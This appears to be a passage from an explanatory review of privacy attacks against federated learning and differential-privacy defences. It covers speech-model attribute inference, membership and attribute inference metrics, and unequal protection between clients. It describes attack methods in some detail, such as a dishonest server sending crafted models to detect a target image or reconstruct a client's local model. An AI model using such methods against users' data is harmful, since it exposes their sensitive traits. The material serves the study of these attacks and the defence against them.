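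### Was the attacker too weak?

The server in this experiment had only 80 labelled updates to learn from, eight from each client. The model had about 178,000 parameters, so at σ = 0.1 the noise was 42 times as long as a clipped update. The attacker used principal component analysis to find 50 directions, as Li and colleagues had done, but had to find them in the noisy updates. With so few updates, most of the directions it found probably came from the noise.

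A server that knew the direction of each client's updates would do far better. Suppose the ten clients' updates have the full length C and are perpendicular to one another. At σ = 0.2, the server could identify the sender of a single update more than 99% of the time. At σ = 1, it would be right 34% of the time with a single update, and about 95% of the time with 12 updates that it knew came from the same client. Real updates may be less distinct, and a server would have to estimate the directions from similar data or from many more rounds. Still, failure with 80 examples is weak evidence of what a well-prepared server could do.

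*IntraShuffler* (2026) describes such a server. Using information about how the clients calibrate their noise, it can train a second model to remove noise of that strength from their updates. It can then link updates from the same client, even after a shuffling step has removed the senders' names. In the system it attacks, clients choose different privacy budgets, and the server has access to each update's budget level. Updates from clients with larger budgets contain less noise and are easier to link. This denoising can't defeat a valid guarantee, but it can exploit a weak one much more fully than the classifiers in the motion experiment did.

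Akarma and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test attackers who adapt to the defence. They also propose a method that needs no noise, in which separate groups of clients each train their own model. The server correctly identified the sender within a group 50%, 33% and 20% of the time for groups of two, three and five clients, the same rate as guessing. Their proof that the server can't do better assumes that the updates within a group look alike, which is hard to reconcile with their first experiment, where the server recognised all ten clients almost perfectly.

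### Noise on the data and a dishonest server

Clients can also add noise to their data before training, which gives everything they calculate from that data the same protection. *Theoretically Unmasking Inference Attacks Against LDP-Protected Clients in Federated Vision Models* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) tests this defence against a server that sends out an altered model. It studies membership inference, in which the server already has a complete image and tries to determine whether a client trained on it.

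In one attack, the server sets the parameters of two layers so that they measure the distance between each training picture X and the target picture T. A neuron then calculates

max(τ − distance(X, T), 0),

where τ is smaller than the distance between any two different pictures. The neuron responds only if X is the target, and only then does one particular entry of the client's gradient differ from zero. The server just has to check that entry. If the client adds noise to its pictures, the attack fails when the noise moves the target too far from its original, or moves another picture close enough to be mistaken for it.

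Nguyen and colleagues confirm the classic limit on the attacker's success when the privacy guarantee covers the whole image, which is 80% at ε = 1.4 and 99.8% at ε = 6. The attack's success rate came close to 100% as ε approached 6. In a test with small photographs, bringing that rate below 80% lowered the model's accuracy by at least 20%.

A second attack used the attention layers of larger vision models, and its success rate approached 100% at ε = 3 and above. The classic limit at ε = 3 is 95%, so a higher rate there would mean that the privacy budget doesn't cover the whole image. This may be because the clients add noise to the numerical summaries of small patches, and an image contains many patches.

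These experiments don't show whether the server could infer an unknown attribute. In principle, the server could use the same method to test two versions of a record that differ only in that attribute, but it would need the rest of the record.

### Noise only where the secret is

Differential privacy normally requires enough noise to protect everything about a record, even if only one part is sensitive. *Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes* (Mahloujifar, Guo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a guarantee that covers just the sensitive part. The engineers first decide which features are public. Two datasets then count as neighbours only if they differ in one record and that record's public features are the same in both. In a photograph of a car, for example, everything but the number plate could be public.

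To use this in training, they split each record's effect on the model in two:

loss on the full record = (loss on the full record − loss on the public part) + loss on the public part.

Only the term in brackets needs clipping and noise, because the last term contains nothing secret. If the public part predicts the total well, the term in brackets is small, so engineers can clip it tightly and therefore add less noise. In a simple model whose only secret is each record's label, the largest possible contribution falls from √2 to 1, which halves the variance of the noise at the same privacy budget.

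If a training step used the public part of a record, an observer might learn that it also used the secret part. That would remove the privacy benefit of keeping the random sample secret. Mahloujifar and colleagues avoid this by drawing separate random batches for the two parts.

One test of the method used shopping records with 600 features and treated 100 of them as public, along with the label the model had to predict. Accuracy was 10 to 20 percentage points higher than with ordinary noise at every privacy budget tested. It was still only 24% at ε = 4 and 47% at ε = 8, so the remaining noise still reduced accuracy considerably. The gain was smaller on advertising data, where the private features contained most of the useful information.

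The improvement was larger for a model that generates pictures of animal faces, which used blurred versions of the training pictures as the public part. Its quality score (lower is better) was 287 with ordinary noise at ε = 8 and 102 with the new method. Training on the blurred pictures alone gave 149, and training without protection gave 25.

Mahloujifar and colleagues prove the same kind of limit for the secret part of a record as for ordinary differential privacy. An attacker's success rate is at most 1 − f(baseline), where the baseline is now the success rate of the best guess by someone who knows the public features. This baseline is fair only if those features really are public. If someone can guess a person's sex correctly from the public features 95% of the time, the baseline is 95%, and the guarantee does not lower it. The model may also memorise and reproduce every public feature,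 and an attacker may be able to tell whose records were in the training data. Mahloujifar and colleagues give the example of a picture of the Batmobile, whose owner anyone can guess without reading the number plate.

They argue that the method can still improve privacy in practice, because engineers who find that ordinary noise reduces accuracy too much often settle for a very large ε. Protecting only what is sensitive may let them choose a much smaller ε.

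They leave federated learning to future work, and Ines's case shows two difficulties. The guarantee covers one record, but her sex is audible in all her recordings, so engineers would need a version that covers everything on her phone. They would also have to specify which part of a recording is public. That is easier for a photograph, where a number plate occupies one corner, than for speech, where pitch and resonance reveal the speaker's sex in almost every syllable. A public part that didn't reveal her sex would have to leave out much of the sound that an emotion model learns from.

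## Which users stay exposed, and how their share is counted

Most of the attack results so far are averages over everyone in a test. An average can look harmless even when an attacker has learned with high confidence something about a few people.

### What average accuracy hides

Suppose 10,000 people help train a speech model, and 5% of them, or 500, have a speech disorder. Someone who answers "no" for everybody is right 95% of the time but learns nothing about anyone. An attacker who can read the updates flags the 100 people whose updates most strongly suggest the disorder and answers "no" for the rest. If 80 of those 100 have the disorder, the attacker is right about 9,560 people. Accuracy rises only from 95% to 95.6%, even though the attacker has correctly identified 80 people with the disorder.

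| Measure | In this example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 9,560 of 10,000, or 95.6% | How often is the attacker right, averaged over everyone? |
| Precision | 80 of 100, or 80% | If the attacker flags someone, how likely is the claim to be true? |
| Coverage | 100 of 10,000, or 1% | About what share of users does the attacker make a claim? |
| True-positive (detection) rate | 80 of 500, or 16% | What share of the people with the disorder does the attacker find? |
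| False-alarm rate | 20 of 9,500, or 0.2% | What share of the people without it does the attacker wrongly flag? |

The right comparison for the 80% precision is 5%, because 100 people picked at random would include about five with the disorder.

Researchers often report the true-positive rate at a fixed low false-alarm rate, such as 1%. This lets them compare attacks on common and rare attributes, but it doesn't measure how often the attacker is right about the people flagged. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the attacker would wrongly flag 95 of the 9,500 people without the disorder. If the attacker still found only 80 of the 500 people with it, fewer than half of those flagged would have the disorder.

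A differential-privacy guarantee can limit such a list. If the noisy updates are the attacker's only evidence, and a guarantee of μ = 1 covers changes to this attribute, an attacker who makes 20 false alarms can find about 16 of the 500 people on average. Finding 80 requires a μ of about 1.9, which corresponds to an ε of about 9 at δ = 0.00001.

### What "x% of users are identifiable" leaves out

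Someone could describe the same attack as identifying 0.8%, 1% or 16% of users. The first two figures are shares of all users, with 0.8% counting only correct claims and 1% counting all claims. The third is the share of users with the disorder whom the attacker correctly identified. A reader also needs to know the attacker's confidence threshold. With a lower threshold, the attacker might flag 1,000 people instead of 100 and find 250 of the 500 who have the disorder, but three out of four claims would then be false.

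The claim must also include the baseline and what information the attacker has, such as similar recordings to learn from or other facts about each person. The number of updates matters too. In the speech emotion experiments, an attacker facing the same noise reached 61% with one update and about 82% with all of them.

Finally, "identifiable" can refer to a person or to an attribute. *VoxGuard* (2025), a method for evaluating privacy in speech, tests these separately. It tests attribute privacy by trying to detect a particular attribute in a recording, such as a woman's voice, and user privacy by trying to identify the speaker. An attribute that thousands of people share doesn't identify anyone by itself. But when a server receives an update from Ines's phone, the update is already linked to her, so inferring the attribute reveals something about her. Al-Ali and colleagues also note that a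 speech disorder combined with location data can single out one user.

A complete statement might read: "An attacker with public recordings and 20 updates from each phone can make claims about 1% of users, and 80% of these claims are right. Without the updates, 10% would be right."

### How the baseline changes the verdict

*Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (Francis and Wagner, 2025) proposes a score that accounts for both precision and coverage. It cites earlier attacks that re-identified only a few people with high confidence, such as 2 of 50 Netflix users. Such an attack could look weak if its results were averaged over all 50.

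Their method works like this:

1. The attacker gives each answer a confidence score and abstains when the score is below a threshold.
2. For each threshold, calculate the precision P and the coverage R, which Francis and Wagner call "recall".
3. Combine them into P · (1 − (log R/log 0.0001)³), and keep the best result over all thresholds. With these settings, coverage matters little until it becomes very small.
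4. Do the same for a baseline, which is the best available prediction from the original data without the target's record.
5. Calculate (attack score − baseline score)/(1 − baseline score). They consider a result below 0.5 safe and one above 0.75 serious.

The attack on the 10,000 users scores 0.70. Against a blind guesser who answers "yes" and is right 5% of the time, the final result is 0.68, which counts as a risk. If someone could use age and medical history to flag 100 people with 60% precision, the baseline score would rise to 0.53 and the final result would fall to 0.37, which counts as safe, even though the attacker's list is the same.

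If "no" answers counted too, someone who always answers "no" would score 0.95, and the attack would appear to achieve nothing. Francis and Wagner's software avoids this by testing fewer people with the common value, so that they make up only half of those tested.

A poor baseline can also make a harmless prediction look like an attack. In one example, an attacker infers the sex of construction workers, 98% of whom are men. Answering "man" every time looks very successful compared with a coin toss, but anyone could do it without the data. The early attack on the warfarin model had a similar problem. Its gain was 22 percentage points over a guess based only on how common each genetic marker was, but only 3 points over the same attack on people outside the training data.

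Francis and Wagner tested their measure with 8,883 attacks on nine datasets, which they anonymised by swapping values between records. The attacker found the released record most similar to the target and took the unknown value from it. When 80% of the values were swapped, every attack counted as safe under both their measure and an older one. When only 20% were swapped, about 25% of the attacks counted as safe under the older measure but risky or serious under the new one. The reverse was true in 1.5% of cases. A version with the new baseline but no abstentions still missed 17%, so most of the difference came from letting the attacker skip doubtful cases.

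Francis and Wagner call the older verdicts incorrect, but that judgment depends on accepting their formula and thresholds. They also consider it safe if an attacker can make claims about only one person in 1,000, even with 96% precision against a baseline of 20%, because few attackers would bother. This reasoning is less convincing for federated learning, because a server with updates from a million phones could run the attack automatically and make about 960 correct claims.

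### Choosing the people who are easiest to attack

Francis and Wagner's baseline assumes someone who can learn from all the original records except the target's. In *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025) object that no outsider has records that match the private data so closely. They recommend comparing attacks with imputation from the imperfect data a real attacker might have. This comparison counts population leakage as well as individual leakage, whereas Francis and Wagner's baseline isolates individual leakage.

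Kabir and colleagues also tested whether an attacker can find the most exposed people without knowing anyone's true value for the sensitive attribute. The attacker fills in each possible value and measures how much the model's confidence changes. The confidence changes more in groups where the attribute is closely linked to the model's prediction, so the attacker ranks the groups by the size of the change and attacks only those at the top.

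The table shows accuracy on US census records from a centrally trained model without noise.

| Method | Everyone | Chosen tenth, by occupation | Chosen tenth, by four attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the model | 70–71% | 82% | 87% |
| Imputation from closely matching data | 74% | 82% | 78% |
| Imputation from poorly matching data | 65% | 65% | 69% |

The attacker raised accuracy from about 70% to as much as 87% by attacking only a tenth of the people. But when the attacker chose that tenth by occupation, imputation from closely matching data was equally accurate, so the model revealed little beyond a pattern in the population. The 87% is stronger evidence that the model helped, although the tenth was selected separately for each method, so the figures don't cover the same people.

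### Which traits speech updates reveal

Al-Ali and colleagues tested which traits a server can infer when phones adapt a speech recogniser to their owners' voices. Each simulated phone trained on one recording and returned its model. As in the speech emotion attack, the attacker trained copies of the model on public recordings, then summarised each block of parameters by its mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum. This reduced one model's 244 million parameters to 1,916 numbers. The attacker averaged these numbers for each group of speakers and assigned a new model to the group with the closest average. The paper describes this as an attack on weight differences, although its formula uses the returned parameters themselves. All the copies start from the same model, so only the changes made in training can distinguish them.

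The three speech recognisers were Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT, both trained on 960 hours of English audiobooks, and Whisper, trained on 680,000 hours of speech in many languages. The table shows the attacker's accuracy.

| Trait | Wav2Vec2 | HuBERT | Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 64% | 63% | 46% |
| Age: 18–24 or 35–44 | 100% | 97% | 94% |
| Native or non-native accent | 100% | 80% | 93% |
| Dysarthria, a speech disorder | 59% | 76% | 81% |
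| Calm or angry | 52% | 67% | 83% |
| Happy or sad | 50% | 54% | 75% |
| Calm or fearful | 46% | 48% | 73% |

Guessing would be right about half the time, because the groups were equal or nearly equal in size. The tests were also small, with dysarthria recordings from 15 people and emotional speech from 24 actors. The accent test had about 50 speakers, so even a perfect score is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of 11% for native speakers.

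These percentages don't translate directly into a share of exposed users. Suppose 5% of 10,000 users have a non-native accent, and an attack correctly classifies 93% of them and 93% of native speakers. It would flag 465 of the 500 non-native speakers but also 665 native speakers, so only 41% of the users it flagged would have a non-native accent.

Al-Ali and colleagues suggest that a trait leaks more if it was rare in the model's original training data, because unfamiliar speech causes larger and more distinctive changes to the model. The audiobooks had many male and female readers but only native speakers, which fits the results for sex and accent. The results for age fit less well, since adults of different ages read audiobooks. Accent also leaked from Whisper, even though its training data was much more varied.

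A second experiment tested the explanation directly. The attacker had to choose among ten accents and was right at least 90% of the time for each. Al-Ali and colleagues then trained the shared model on 137 recordings of other people with these accents and repeated the attack. Its accuracy fell to at most 20% for every accent. For five accents that were in neither set of recordings, the attack still identified between 79% and 100% of speakers.

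All these speakers read the same sentence, so the 137 recordings also trained the model on that sentence. This alone could have made later updates smaller and less revealing. The result for the five other accents is evidence against this explanation if it came from the retrained model, but the paper doesn't specify which model produced it.

Al-Ali and colleagues' study shows that the exposed trait depends on the model. Sex was hard to infer from their speech recognisers, but in the speech emotion experiments an attacker inferred it with 86% recall from one update without noise. Al-Ali and colleagues didn't test clipping or noise, so their study doesn't show how much noise would stop the attack.

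### Reconstructing a client's own model

In a 2025 AAAI paper, Diana and colleagues attacked models that predict a number, such as a person's income or medical costs. Their attacker already knows everything about a client's records except one attribute. The attacker tries each possible value and keeps the one that gives the smallest prediction error.

For a linear model and an attribute with two values, they prove that the attacker is right in at least

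1 − 4E/w²

of the cases, where E is the model's mean squared error on the client's records and w is the amount by which the attribute changes the prediction. The attacker chooses the wrong value only if the model's error on that record is at least w/2, so each mistake adds at least w²/4 to the total squared error. Suppose smoking adds $20,000 to a predicted medical bill and the typical error, √E, is $5,000. The attacker must then be right at least 75% of the time.

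The smaller the error on the client's own records, the better this guarantee is for the attacker. The best model for the attack is therefore one trained on this client's data alone, and the attacker can approximate it in three ways:

- **Solving for it.** In a linear model trained on all of a client's records at each step, the change that the client sends back depends linearly on how far the model it received is from its best local model. With d parameters, an attacker who sees d + 1 suitable exchanges can calculate the best local model exactly.
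- **Using the last update.** For a neural network, a passive attacker takes the last model the client returned.
- **Interfering with training.** A dishonest server sends the client a version of its own model instead of the shared average, so the client keeps fitting its own data. The server adjusts the model each time, which speeds up the process and makes the attack harder to notice.

Diana and colleagues tested the last two methods on neural networks, then repeated the tests with noise that gave each record a guarantee of ε = 1.

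| Data and attribute | Passive, no noise | Active for 50 rounds, no noise | Passive, ε = 1 | Active for 50 rounds, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical costs, smoking | 96% | 97% | 94% | 94% |
| Incomes in Louisiana, sex | 75% | 94% | 49% | 71% |
| Incomes across the US, sex | 56% | 78% | 58% | 57% |

The results without noise are averages over all clients, while those with noise come from one randomly chosen client, so the differences only roughly measure the noise's effect. Diana and colleagues also don't report the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. If a fifth of the people smoked, for instance, always guessing "non-smoker" would be right 80% of the time.

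Noise did little to stop the attacker from inferring who smoked, probably because smokers tend to have higher medical bills and the attacker knew everyone's bill. A guarantee for single records doesn't hide this kind of pattern. In the income data, the noise seems to have removed most of the active attack's gains, though the dishonest server still inferred sex correctly 71% of the time in Louisiana.

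Differences between clients made the attacks more successful. For the Louisiana test, Diana and colleagues divided the records so that some clients held mostly high-earning men and low-earning women, and others mostly the reverse. At the setting in the table, about 90% of a client's records followed its pattern, so someone who knew that pattern and each person's income could infer sex correctly about 90% of the time. The shared model blends the two opposite patterns, but an attacker can tell from a client's own model which pattern its records follow. Clients with fewer records were also more exposed, because a model can fit a small dataset more closely.

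### Why the same noise protects people unequally

*FinP* (2025) is a method for making privacy risks more equal between clients. It starts from a similar observation, that a client with unusual data is more likely to overfit, which makes it easier for a server to trace a record to that client.

Engineers set the noise for a contribution of the maximum length C, but many contributions are shorter. If Ines's update in round t has length L_t after clipping, the separation for adding or removing her is

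μ = √(L₁² + … + L_T²)/(σC).

Once a model predicts most users' data well, their updates become small, but users whose data it predicts badly keep producing large ones.

Suppose σ is 10, everyone takes part in 100 rounds, and updates have length 0.2C for a typical person and the full length C for an unusual one. The separation is then 0.2 for the typical person and 1 for the unusual one. Swapping one version of a person's data for another can double the separation. If both versions produce updates of the same length, an attacker can guess an evenly split attribute correctly at most 58% of the time for the typical person and 84% for the unusual one.

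The 84% is also the limit for everyone else, because clipping shortens any longer update to C. Even someone whose voice is unlike any other in the federation can't be more exposed than that through their own updates. To lower the limit to 69%, engineers would have to double the noise for everyone, including people whose exposure is already below 69%.

Yu, Kamath and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent*, calculated a separate ε for individual records from the lengths of their contributions during centralised training. For a model trained on small photographs, the guarantee for everyone was ε = 7.8, but individual values went as low as 1.0. About 35% of records reached the maximum of 7.8. In the easier task of recognising handwritten digits, only about 3% reached the maximum.

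Records that the model predicted badly generally had less protection. In a test of recognising sex from face photographs, the racial group with the lowest accuracy had an average ε 35% higher than the group with the highest accuracy. Individual ε values describe one completed training run, so engineers can't promise them in advance. They also depend on private data, so publishing them could reveal something about the people concerned.

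Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection*, used membership attacks to measure differences in exposure. They defined risk as the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate and compared the most and least exposed groups. When the attack set a separate threshold for each record, the gap for handwritten digits was 4.9 percentage points without noise and 3.5 at ε = 10, and stronger noise reduced it further. An attack with one threshold for all records detected less risk and suggested that noise slightly widened the gap, from 2.5 to 2.6 points.

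The differences aren't always large. *PQFed* (2025), which also tested membership attacks on small images, found that they worked almost equally well against every client, especially at ε = 10 or below. But a client's average can hide exposed records, just as an average over all users can hide exposed people.

Yang and colleagues reduced the gap for handwritten digits from 3.5 to 2.9 points by clipping more tightly in groups that contributed more to the model's changes. This lowered the model's accuracy from 94.5% to 92.6%. The method also requires whoever sets the clipping lengths to know each person's group, which is a drawback in federated learning when a sensitive attribute such as ethnicity defines the groups.
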